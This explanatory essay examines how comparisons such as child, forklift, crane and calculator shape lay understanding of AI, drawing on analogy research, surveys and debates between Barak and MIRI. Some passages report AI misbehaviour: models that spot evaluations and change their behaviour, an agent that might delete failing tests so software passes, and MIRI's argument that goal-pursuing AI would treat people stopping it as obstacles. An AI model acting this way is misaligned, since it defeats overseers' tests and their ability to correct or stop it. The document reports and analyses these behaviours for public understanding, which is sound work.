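# Explaining advanced AI to non-specialists: why plain-language accounts of what AI systems will do are hard to give

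## What an explanation of AI has to convey, and how comparisons work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things that used to require a human mind, such as holding a conversation, writing software or summarising a contract. Most people who have to form a view of these systems, including most voters and legislators, have no technical training. They depend on plain-language accounts, which describe AI in everyday words and very often compare it to something familiar. For example, someone who asks what AI is might hear that it is like a child, because it learns from whatever is around it.

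That sentence could answer "How does it work?", "What can it do now?" or "What will it, or the systems that come after it, do?", but it answers some of these better than others. It is roughly right about how AI works, since engineers do not type in a modern system's knowledge fact by fact. It is badly wrong about what AI can do now. A child who manages hard sums also manages easy ones, whereas AI systems may solve advanced problems and still struggle with simpler tasks, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As an answer about the future, the comparison amounts to a forecast, because children grow up at a known pace into a known kind of adult. The assessment makes no such forecast and states that progress up to 2030 could slow, level off or speed up.

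A speaker may intend the sentence only to describe how AI works. The listener cannot know that, and will probably use the sentence for the other two purposes as well.

### Programs that someone wrote and systems that someone trained

A program that calculates income tax follows rules that a programmer typed, such as "if income is above this amount, apply that rate." Anyone who can read the code can say what the program will do with a salary that nobody has entered yet. Large programs do surprise their makers, but an engineer can usually trace the surprise to particular lines and change them.

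A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, does not allow this. It is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text one piece at a time. Each piece, called a token, is a word or part of a word. The code that people wrote for the model mostly describes how to multiply long lists of numbers, and it could be the same whether the model turned out polite or rude, good at chess or bad at it. Those differences come from the numbers. A large model has many billions of them, and no person chose them. An automatic procedure adjusted them a little at a time, at first to make the model better at predicting existing text and later to make its own attempts earn better scores. An engineer can't check the code for a rule against lying to the user, because no line of it contains one.

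An agent is an AI system that is given a task and takes many steps towards it, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It is usually built around a language model. The model writes some of its text in an agreed format, which ordinary software treats as a command, for example to open a page or run a file. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This cycle repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the assessment that Bengio chairs, defines agents as systems that "act in the world with limited human oversight". According to the report, agents had become more capable and reliable over the preceding year but were still prone to basic errors. For a lay listener, the practical difference from a chatbot is that an agent's mistakes can include harmful actions, such as deleting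 a folder, as well as bad text.

Developers cannot tell from a trained system's code how it will behave, so they find out mainly by testing it. How models acquire abilities and come to behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to a passage from the Safety Report quoted in Computer Weekly. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press announcement, states that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so test results may not show how they will behave in real use. Tests can also stop measuring improvement as models become more capable. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a risk report that covered Model 2, a model it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026),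 the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Someone who explains a bridge to the public is simplifying an existing design, and an engineer can check the explanation against the drawings. Explaining how a language model works is similar. Explaining what a model will do is harder because no design specifies its behavior in advance. A company can publish a description of how it wants its model to behave, but the model may not follow it. So a person who compares an AI system to something familiar is often forecasting its behavior from partial evidence, even though the comparison sounds like a plain-language version of known facts.

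### How a comparison carries knowledge across

Psychologists have a fairly exact theory of what listeners do with a comparison. Dedre Gentner, in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), treated an analogy as a mapping from a familiar thing, the source (Gentner's own word is "base"), to an unfamiliar thing, the target. What a person knows about either consists of objects, attributes of single objects ("the sun is yellow") and relations between objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). The listener pairs up the objects, writing $b_i \to t_i$ for a source object and its partner in the target, and then follows three rules:

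- Drop the attributes: $A(b_i)$ does not become $A(t_i)$.
- Try to keep the relations: $R(b_i, b_j)$ becomes $R(t_i, t_j)$.
- Where there are many relations to choose from, prefer those that belong to a connected system, in which further relations such as "causes" tie them to one another. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

Gentner's example is the statement that an atom is like the solar system. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. People who understand the comparison carry over the relations "attracts" and "revolves around", but not the attribute "yellow". They also treat similar-looking relations differently. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but they carry over only "more massive than".

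Systematicity explains why mass matters in the comparison between the solar system and the atom, while temperature does not. Mass belongs to a set of quantities that constrain one another. The attraction between two bodies is $F = Gmm'/R^2$, where $m$ and $m'$ are their masses, $R$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the attraction weakens, the distance grows, and if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would go round the planet. The atom has a matching law, $F = -qq'/R^2$, with electric charges in place of masses. Temperature appears in neither law. A listener only needs to sense, however vaguely, that force, mass and motion are related and that heat is separate, and can do so without knowing the equations.

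The same example shows how a well-formed inference can be false. Planets follow definite paths, so a student may conclude that electrons do too, but in quantum mechanics they do not. The mapping rules do not rule out this mistake, because they operate on the structure of what the listener knows about the source. Whether the result holds in the target is, in Gentner's words, "a separate matter".

An audience new to AI is at a disadvantage in making that separate check. Four decades later, Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025) listed what the check involves: the inferences must be consistent with the mapping, they must not contradict what the person already knows about the target, and they should bear on the purpose at hand. An engineer who hears that AI is like a child can immediately reject many of the implications because they know how AI works. Someone who needs the comparison to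 understand AI has little knowledge with which to reject them. Gentner also notes that a good mapping makes differences stand out between things that play the same role on both sides. When an atom is compared to the solar system, the pull of the nucleus plays the same role as the pull of the sun, so it is natural to ask how they differ, and the answer (electric charge in one case, gravity in the other) is informative. When AI is compared to a child, the natural question is what plays the role of growing up. A speaker who raises and answers that question corrects much of what is misleading in the comparison.

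Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, used electricity to test whether people reason from comparisons or only borrow their vocabulary. People commonly picture electricity either as water in pipes or as a crowd pushing through gates. Both pictures support the basic idea that more push gives more flow, but they help with different problems when parts are connected side by side. Two batteries side by side drive no more current than one, which is easy to see with water because two tanks at the same height give the same pressure as one. Two resistors side by side let through more current than one. The crowd is the better picture for this, because two gates let through twice as many people, while someone thinking of water tends to see two obstacles and predict less flow.

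In a first experiment, seven students consistently used the water picture and eight the crowd picture. The water group did better on batteries and the crowd group on resistors. One person in an interview got the resistor problem wrong while thinking of pipes, then got it right after the experimenter suggested thinking of people and gates. In a second experiment, 18 people learned one of the pictures from a page of text, and the results only partly matched the prediction. Those who learned about crowds did better on resistors, but those who learned about water tanks did no better on batteries, apparently because they did not understand water tanks. They also did poorly on questions about tanks alone.

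These samples are tiny and the second result is weak, but the experiments measured the right thing, which is whether people's predictions about the target change with the comparison they have in mind. They also showed that listeners can carry over only what they believe about the source, and those beliefs may be wrong. This problem is easy to overlook when choosing a comparison for AI.

### What audiences already have in mind

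People bring their own comparisons to an explanation. Without guidance, they tend to be reminded of things that look like the case at hand, even when a less similar-looking case would teach them more. Gentner cites a study in which people had to build a persuasive analogy for a new situation and could draw on popular films they had seen. 70 percent used the film when it resembled the situation on the surface, compared with 30 percent when the two shared underlying relations but looked different. Because chatbots converse fluently, as people do, audiences are likely to compare them to people.

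In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, report that about three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot. Eight percent named robots or science fiction (including *The Terminator*), 7 percent images and videos, 6 percent generative AI or language models, and 3 percent search engines. Ninety-six percent had heard at least a little about AI, and 48 percent had heard a lot, up from 26 percent in 2022. About half did not use chatbots.

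Agents have no category of their own among the answers that at least 3 percent of people gave. So when a speaker says "AI" and means a system that works through a long task by itself, much of the audience thinks of a program that answers questions. They may then apply even a good comparison to the wrong kind of system.

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *From tools to thieves*, in which they recruited 12,933 Americans through an online survey platform between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. The researchers wanted to know how people were thinking, so they told participants that accuracy did not matter. They removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups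 by hand into 20.

No single comparison dominated the answers. The most common were a tool and a brain (10 percent each), followed by a search engine (9 percent), an assistant and a robot (8 percent each), and a computer (7 percent). Libraries, genies, mirrors and children each made up around 4 or 5 percent, and gods 1 percent. Thieves, which appear in the title, made up 57 answers, or half of one percent.

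The prompt asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, but many of the answers were about something else. One person compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", which is a claim about what AI can do now. Another compared it to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous, which is a view about what AI may do later. Ordinary speakers evidently do not separate these three questions, even when a researcher asks only one of them.

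Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each metaphor was to see whether the metaphors were changing. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in a sentence expressing the metaphor. The teacher metaphor counts as human-like, for example, because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34 percent over the period. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. A score for warmth rose by 41 percent, and a score for competence fell by 8 percent.

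The warmth and competence scores are somewhat suspect. They depend on how close an answer is to lists of warm and competent words, and the researchers' examples of answers that scored as warm include "It grinds my gears". Such errors may average out over thousands of answers. The shift towards human comparisons is easier to trust, because it also appears in the plain counts of metaphors. The comparisons people choose are also related to their trust in AI. Age, gender, race, date and use of AI tools together explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the scores raised this to 21 percent. This is a correlation, and people who already trust AI may choose friendlier comparisons. The data stop in August 2024, so they describe a public that had encountered chatbots but few agents.

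### Fifty-five comparisons and one test

Experts don't agree on an analogy for AI either. In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies from expert, policy and public debate, sorted them by the aspect of AI they focus on, and listed the concerns each one highlights for policymakers. The table gives one analogy from each of his five groups.

| Aspect of AI | Comparison | Concerns it brings forward |
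|---|---|---|
| What it is | A product, like other information technology | Product-safety rules, business as usual |
| How it works | An evolutionary process | Unpredictable and sometimes perverse solutions |
| How people relate to it | An animal | Protection from abuse, liability for what it does |
| How people use it | A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states, proliferation |
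| What side effects it has | A pollutant of society | Less reliable information online |

Several of these comparisons can be apt at once and still lead to different laws. Maas points out that comparing AI to a product makes existing safety rules look sufficient, although those rules do not cover risks that arise during development. The choice of comparison matters even more in court, because judges often decide new cases by their likeness to old ones. A 1996 American law shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker might claim some of that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but might be liable for every false statement it produces if it is more like an author. On copyright, *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, quotes Michiel Smit's argument that if AI is a brain, then training is learning,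 and copyright holders cannot object to it any more than they can object to schoolchildren reading. If AI is instead a paintbrush, the person holding it should own the picture.

It is less certain how much wording alone changes opinion. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, most people favoured law-and-order measures whether they read about crime as a "beast" or as a "virus", but the majority was smaller among those who read "virus", who gave more weight to public-health-style measures. A comparison probably has more influence in a courtroom, where it can decide which body of law applies, than in a single newspaper paragraph.

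Maas declines to rank the 55 analogies. He thinks an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose, and he recommends asking which features it brings forward, which it hides and what follows from hiding them. That is sensible advice for a legislator with time to compare several analogies, but it is less help to a listener who gets one and acts on it. Even if an analogy is not itself true or false, the expectations a person draws from it are, and we can check many of them. We can therefore judge a comparison with a crane, a calculator or a power plant by asking what a listener would predict from it and whether the prediction would be right.

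The library comparison, which 5 percent of the people in Cheng and colleagues' study had in mind, shows how the test works. One of them described a librarian who could recite information about every book on the shelves. A listener would correctly predict that AI can say something about almost any subject. The listener would also wrongly predict that everything it recites is in some book, since language models sometimes produce statements, and even references, that have no source. The listener would also assume that the system can't book a flight or change files on a computer, because a librarian reciting from books does neither, and would be wrong if the system were an agent rather than a bare chatbot.

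An account may lead a listener to expect that AI in 2030 will be much like today's, or that it will certainly have surpassed everyone at everything. Nobody can check either prediction yet, but we can compare the listener's confidence with that of people who study the question. If those people think several outcomes are possible and the listener comes away sure of one, the listener has learned something false about the state of the evidence.

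## Cranes and forklifts: machines stronger than people

Cranes, forklifts and bulldozers are much stronger than people, and writers have used them to make two points about AI. One is that a forklift is very strong but has no plans of its own, so perhaps an AI system could be very intelligent without having any either. The other is that engineers have built machines stronger than any person, so perhaps they can also build machines more intelligent than any person.

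The first lesson tends to reassure people and the second tends to alarm them, although both could be true. In terms of Gentner's theory, they carry over different relations from the same source. The first is that the driver directs the machine, and the second is that the machine can do more than the driver's body. A listener who hears only one lesson will form expectations about AI from half of the comparison.

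### Strength without aims

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out the first lesson in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He starts from two claims that many people accept: more computing power, or a bigger brain, gives more intelligence, and more intelligence gives more influence over one's surroundings. These claims are unsettling when companies train larger systems every year, and more so because our ancestors also became better at choosing their own goals as they evolved greater intelligence. Barak calls this ability agency, and asks whether it has to come with intelligence.

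Physical strength suggests that a machine can make people more capable without having a purpose of its own. Olga Liashchuk, a strength athlete, can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but is stronger than Liashchuk when driving a forklift. If strength means what someone can get done, it belongs to the driver and the machine together. People can also combine several machines for one heavy job or divide them among many light ones, and the machines need no purpose for this either.

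Barak's candidate for an intelligence forklift is a language model after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict existing text. Many problems are special cases of that task. For example, someone could give a model all of last year's physics papers and ask for the next one. Barak thinks a model that kept improving at this would arguably become arbitrarily intelligent, but would still be a general problem-solver that needs someone to supply the text it continues, as a forklift needs a driver.

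The driver need not be a person, because developers can turn such a model into an agent by training it further or simply by describing an agent in the prompt. Barak therefore does not rule out dangerous agents. He concludes that if nearly all of an agent's intelligence comes from a forklift that other agents can also use, a world of many agents with competing aims is more likely than a world with one dominant agent. He adds that the world of many agents "might not be safer".

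A reader commenting on *GPT as an intelligence forklift*, the version of the post on the forum LessWrong, asked what it means to call intelligence and agency independent. The reader agreed that something could have a lot of one and little of the other, but thought that the two do tend to occur together, because the practical ways of producing either usually produce both. The reader argued that a network that learns to carry out many difficult tasks also becomes goal-directed and picks up knowledge of the world. The reader granted that training on prediction gives mostly intelligence, but added that people can easily turn the result into an agent and that competition gives them a reason to.

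Barak did not dispute that people can build useful agents, but replied that their intelligence comes mostly from pre-training. Pre-training makes trillions of small adjustments to a model, and developers could not make that many if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. For a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, 99.9 percent of the training computation would therefore go to predicting text, with a small amount of further training and some instructions added afterward.

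The 99.9 percent figure dates from 2023, and developers have since put a much larger share of their computing into reinforcement learning, the later stage that scores a model's own attempts. Even in 2023, the share of computation was weak evidence of how a system would behave. A forklift's steering gear is a small part of its weight but determines where it goes. If a thin added layer can turn a text predictor into a stock trader, the people it trades with still have to deal with a stock trader. A machine without aims can also do harm. One reader of Barak's post quoted official American estimates that forklifts cause 85 deaths and 34,900 serious injuries a year.

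Barak soon warned against explaining AI through such comparisons, in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). One of its examples is the word "computer", which originally meant a person who did calculations for a living. Electronic computers eventually eliminated that job, but someone who predicted their future from their name would have missed nearly all of their effect. Barak is suspicious of any article of the form "AI is like X", particularly one for the general public, and recommends saying instead that one aspect of AI is like X, or that one type of system, used in a certain way, is like X.

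Under that rule, the forklift comparison would become something like "a language model that only answers questions, used by someone who decides what to do with each answer, is like a forklift". This version is duller than the original, but it stops the listener from applying the comparison to agents.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang uses the forklift for a different purpose in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities. He tells students that having ChatGPT write their essays is "like bringing a forklift into the weight room". People lift weights to become stronger, not because the weights need moving, and Chiang thinks students write essays to learn how to think. A student who hears this can predict that the essay will get finished and that they will be no better at writing the next one alone. This prediction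 concerns only the user, so it holds whether or not the machine has aims and however capable it becomes.

### Why machines need not stop at the human level

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the risks of AI, uses strong machines to teach the second lesson. Its article begins with bulldozers that are stronger than people, aeroplanes that are faster and skyscrapers that are larger, then says that machines can probably become much better than people at solving problems in general.

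The comparison shows only that the human body does not set a limit for machines. A listener may guess that the brain doesn't either, but supporting that guess takes facts about brains and computers, and the article gives several. Evolution could not plan ahead, and humans are the first generally intelligent design that worked, so they are unlikely to be the best one possible. The size of a human brain is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain. Once a company has trained a system, it can also run huge numbers of copies.

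*The Problem* (2025), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes much the same case. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that a developer can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. It concludes that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

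These are decent reasons to think that human ability is not a ceiling, but they are much weaker evidence about how soon or how quickly machines will pass it. A person could know everything about the strength of a modern crane without knowing how many centuries engineers took to reach that strength. *The Problem* does make a claim about speed, and readers argued over that claim.

### A disputed sentence about speed

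The sentence appears in a list of errors that, according to MIRI, lead people to underestimate the danger. One is overestimating human ability compared with what is possible. MIRI writes that as soon as AI can do something at all, "or very soon afterwards", it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. MIRI says this pattern is so common that it barely needs mentioning, and that it would be incredibly strange if it did not hold for science and engineering.

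When MIRI posted the essay on a discussion forum in August 2025, one reader asked for a citation for the claim. It looked false for chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing, programming, online shopping and recognising dogs in pictures. In each of these, AI had spent years between useless and unbeatable. The reader also wondered whether "very soon afterwards" could mean "within ten years".

A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic but thought it corrected the common and mistaken assumption that skilled humans are close to the best possible. The defender also argued that people who need a job done have a threshold. If a company needs fewer than 10 percent errors in sorting pictures, a program with 15 percent errors cannot do the job. The first program that can do it will also be faster and cheaper than a person and will never get tired, so the change is sudden for the company.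 The defender suggested saying instead that once AI systems are at all competitive with human professionals on a task, people usually become unable to compete "within just a handful of years". The first reader found this reasonable.

A lay reader who believes the original version will expect no period in which AI is about as good as people at research or engineering, while one who believes the rewording will expect a few such years. Another critic in the same thread argued that these years matter a great deal for MIRI's conclusion. During them, everyone would see that AI was a very big deal, and researchers could study systems near human level before anyone built stronger ones and use those systems to work on safety. The critic estimated that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

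Someone who had worked on the essay answered that the difference mattered little for its intended readers and that both cases probably end the same way. They thought that covering every rival view in a short introduction would weaken the warning. The critic compared this to telling Americans that an invasion will come on the east coast when it might equally come on the west. Even if the advice is to enlarge the army in either case, people need to know what the speaker expects in order to judge it. The critic seems right, because a general reader has no way to discount an exaggeration, and one who does spot it has a reason to distrust the rest, including the much stronger argument that human ability is not a ceiling.

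### How long machines took to pass people

The research group AI Impacts has collected data that bear directly on the disputed sentence. For a number of tasks, its researchers looked for the year a machine first matched a human beginner and the year one overtook, or came close to overtaking, the best people.

| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
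| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level) | about 20 |
| Naming objects in ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the clearest scale, the Elo rating, which runs from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the strongest person on record. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program played at about 800, although that number comes from a graph whose author gave no source. Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Because one match does not settle who is stronger, AI Impacts dates the crossing to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558. The history of chess counts against the sentence about speed, because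 the crossing took decades, and supports the claim about the ceiling, because programs kept improving for at least 14 years after they had passed everyone. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and Korzekwa (2020), on StarCraft, also found crossings that took decades.

MIRI and AI Impacts seem to contradict each other about how quickly AI surpassed people at Go. MIRI writes that AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the crossing at more than thirty years. The blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out both views, which measure from different starting points. Programs improved slowly for decades at amateur level and then very quickly at professional level. MIRI's other example is AlphaGo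 Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to beating everyone in three days. Those three days cover only one program's training, not the decades people spent working out how to build such a program.

Image recognition fits MIRI's claim best, but the measurements are rough. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the researchers and some friends, five people in all, took the test themselves. They got between 74 and 89 percent right, with a median of 81. The figure for trained performance came from a single person, who had studied the categories and got 94.9 percent right. Programs took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level. One that got 84.7 percent right beat the untrained median in 2012, and one that got about 95.5 percent right beat the trained person in 2015. Despite these scores, AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024)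 reported in January 2024 that people still outperformed these models in real-world use.

Progress was slower for programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the back of the eye. They began just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. So even the more careful rewording, with its "handful of years", is not true in every case.

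It is uncertain how much this tells us about current systems. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that crossing the human range takes "on the order of decades" in narrow skills, but most of its cases are board games, and it says general intelligence may behave differently. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* gives one way this might happen. Human-like AI could cross the range faster if it gains more from extra hardware than the old game programs did.

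Something like this seems to have happened in mathematics. In 2020 one version of the language model GPT-3 got 9 percent of three-digit subtractions right, and a larger version got 94 percent. By late 2026 AI systems had solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI systems went from arithmetic that children learn to research that few people alive can do in about six years, far less time than chess took. That is still much slower than "as soon as" implies, and for several of those years models were about as good as students of various levels. The objector's list included mathematics in August 2025, but a list made today would probably have to treat it differently.

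### Where the comparison with strength breaks down

A crane's strength can be measured in tonnes, so one that lifts ten is twice as strong as one that lifts five, and both are stronger than any person. Intelligence has no agreed unit. AI Impacts knows of no general measure that would make sense across all possible minds, and Barak doubts that one number could even rank mathematicians, because each of the best can prove things that the others can't. Barak considers chess ratings a misleading guide because chess is unusual in having a single scale.

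The lack of a unit does not refute the second lesson. An AI system that did better than the best person at every task anyone set would plainly be superior to people, even without a scale. But statements like "ten times smarter than a human" have no clear meaning, and a drawing that puts a mouse, a person and a machine along one line gives the impression that the machine will pass people in everything at once. Barak and MIRI both reject that picture for the near future. MIRI expects weak AI systems to combine skills far below human level with skills far above it.

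Barak even estimated how long such a mixed period might last. Suppose the hardest skill needs $10^X$ times as much computing as the easiest, and suppose that computing power doubles about every two years, as a rule of thumb called Moore's law has it. A factor of ten then takes

$$2 \times \log_2 10 \approx 6.6 \text{ years},$$

or roughly seven, so the mixed period lasts about $7X$ years. With $X = 3$ that would be about two decades. AI companies have increased their computing much faster than this by spending more money, which would shorten the period, and nobody knows $X$. The estimate is still useful because it shows what the length depends on.

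The crane comparison could convey this unevenness. A crane that lifts a steel beam cannot thread a needle, and people don't consider that a defect. Speakers who use the comparison rarely mention this limit, perhaps because they want to emphasize the machine's strength. Mentioning it would help listeners expect that an AI system might solve a research problem and then make a silly mistake.

The difference in control is more serious. A crane operator decides on each movement and can pull a lever if the load swings towards a wall. With an agent, a person states the result and the system chooses the steps. If someone asks an agent to make a piece of software pass all its tests, the agent might repair the software or it might delete the tests that fail, and the person may learn which only afterwards, if at all. Agents have already taken harmful steps that nobody asked for, and a comparison with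 cranes would not prepare a listener for that.

Barak's version formally allows for this, because the driver of the forklift can be another piece of software. But a lay audience that hears "forklift" will picture a human driver. That picture is more or less right for a chatbot, since someone reads each answer and decides what to do with it. It fits an agent less well, because the system itself makes most of those decisions.

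MIRI thinks that very capable AI cannot be like a forklift, because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. To finish a large project in a world full of surprises, a system has to notice obstacles, change its plan and keep going. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board. Whatever its opponent does, it finds another way to play for a win, though it has no feelings about the opponent. If an AI system worked like that outside a game, MIRI argues, it would treat people who tried to stop it as one more obstacle, like a wall.

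Barak and MIRI disagree less than their comparisons suggest. Barak accepts that there may be no upper limit to a model's intelligence, and MIRI accepts that a system can pursue a goal without human-like desires. They disagree about whether a system can be capable of long, difficult tasks without persistently pursuing goals. Cranes are no evidence either way, because no crane has had to complete a long task without an operator. MIRI lists "overreliance on analogies" as a common error, and Barak would agree that it is one.

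The relevant evidence comes from agents at work. MIRI observes that OpenAI's o1, which plans for longer than its predecessors, is also more tenacious, as MIRI's argument predicts. This is only one model, and tenacity at an assigned task is still far from resistance to being switched off. But observations like this could help a listener decide whether to keep picturing AI as a machine with a human driver.

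## Calculators: machines that are exact at one thing

Comparing AI to a crane leaves listeners to guess how physical work relates to thinking. A calculator already does a kind of mental work, and it does it better than any person without frightening anyone. People have used the calculator comparison to explain how to get good results from a chatbot, to predict that schools will adapt to AI, and to warn that machines will eventually outdo people at everything.

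### "A calculator for words"

In April 2023, many people were using ChatGPT as a search engine. The software developer Simon Willison warned in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"* (2023) that this would get them into trouble. A language model is too small to hold every fact in its training text (one model of the time fitted into a 3.9-gigabyte file), but it will answer any question, sometimes with invented facts. Willison advised users to supply the facts themselves and let the model work on the language. For example, a user can paste in an essay and ask for a summary, or paste in a few paragraphs and ask a question about them.

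In this comparison, the pasted text is like the numbers someone types into a calculator, and summarising or rewriting it is like the arithmetic. The comparison is good advice on using a chatbot, but Willison didn't intend it as a promise of accuracy. In the same post, Willison warns that Bing and Bard, two chatbots that could search the web, sometimes made up statements in text that should have come entirely from their search results.

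Two months later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited Tokyo and spoke to about 700 students, according to Keio University's *Open Dialogue Session Held Between OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Keio Students* (2023). The Japan Times (2023) quoted him as calling ChatGPT "sort of like a calculator for words". He was talking about education, and said teaching and assessment would have to change and take-home essays would probably never be quite the same. The comparison draws on the history of calculators in schools, where teaching adjusted to them and children still learn mathematics.

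Schools' adjustment to calculators is a fair reason to expect them to adjust again, but a chatbot can do more of a student's work than a calculator can. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes an American experiment with questions such as how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. A student with a calculator has to realise that this calls for subtraction before the calculator can do the last step, while a chatbot takes the question as the teacher wrote it and does every step. Ted Chiang's remark about taking a forklift into the weight room therefore applies more strongly to chatbots than to calculators.

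The experiment was about trust, and the researchers had rigged the calculators to give the grandmother's age as 60 instead of 52. Of 120 students, only about one in five noticed anything wrong, and at the end only four said they thought the calculator was faulty. The experiment did not involve chatbots, but it suggests what may happen if people trust a chatbot as they trust a calculator. A mistaken claim in an essay is harder to spot than a wrong age, which is easy to check, and the student who asked for the essay may know too little to spot it.

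### Long division as a warning

Nearly a decade before Willison's post, a writer on the forum LessWrong used the calculator to make people more worried about AI. *AI risk, new executive summary*, which was online by May 2014, points out that nobody would think it sensible to pit the best human mind against a cheap pocket calculator at long division. It gives this as an example of a general tendency. Because computers have focus, patience, speed and memory, they often become much better than people at a task soon after their software can compete.

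Long division is an unusually favourable example. People had known a complete procedure for it for centuries, so engineers only had to build that procedure into a machine. The machine had an immediate advantage because it was faster and did not tire. Nobody had a complete procedure for playing chess well or recognising a dog, and machines took much longer to overtake people at those tasks. The calculator therefore supports a narrower claim, that when people can write down exactly how to do something, a machine will soon do it better than they can.

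Language models also broke the pattern in a way that was hard to foresee in 2014. A computer running a language model reliably carries out billions of multiplications a second, but the model can still get the product of two small numbers wrong. The chip's multiplications are steps in producing text, and none of them is the multiplication the user asked for.

### How 62 × 79 gets an answer

Someone who hears that AI is like a calculator will probably expect it to be exact, repeatable, narrow, harmless and idle until somebody presses a key. A single multiplication can test whether it is exact.

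Calculators differ in design, but a simple one could find 62 × 79 as follows:

1. Set the total to zero.
2. Add 62 to the total nine times, which gives 558.
3. Move 62 one place to the left, which makes it 620, and add that seven times.

The steps amount to

$$62 \times 79 = (9 \times 62) + (70 \times 62) = 558 + 4340 = 4898.$$

To multiply two eight-digit numbers, the machine repeats the cycle of adding and moving eight times. Each addition follows fixed rules, including the rule for carrying, so the calculator never estimates. Many calculators round results that are too long for the display, so they are not perfectly exact, but they round by a fixed rule that the user can learn.

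A language model contains no such procedure unless training happens to have produced something that works like one. It calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks one. If it has to answer straight away, it normally writes the product from left to right, although carrying runs from right to left and the last steps can change the first digit. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) (LLM means "large language model") reports that, without writing out any steps, most models got more than 90 percent of three-digit multiplications right, but even leading models could not do five-digit ones.

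Writing out the steps helps because each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which the model continues, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, was asked to multiply 62 × 79 using ordinary long multiplication. The model correctly wrote 558 and 4340 but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. After further training with reinforcement learning, it got the correct answer.

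These mistakes often look plausible. A model in *Large Language Models* (2026) gave 26,911 for 299 × 89, where the answer is 26,611, and 24,072 for 378 × 64, where the answer is 24,192. Both wrong answers have the right length and begin and end with the right digits, so someone checking by rough estimation would accept them. A person who presses a wrong key on a calculator often gets a result of the wrong size and notices. The same model got both products right when the prompt included the method and a worked example.

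Many current chatbots can use a code tool, exchanging commands and results with it as agents do. The model's command here is a short program such as `print(62 * 79)`. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes this as offloading the computation. A conventional program does the multiplication, so the result is as exact as a calculator's. The model can still put the wrong numbers into the program, choose the wrong operation or not use the tool at all. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations and are still fallible. People who expect an exact answer to a long sum are therefore roughly right if the chatbot uses its tool, and wrong if the same model works without it.

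### The same question twice

Willison conceded in his post that calculators give repeatable results and language models do not, a flaw in the comparison that the writer Andy Baio had pointed out. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time.

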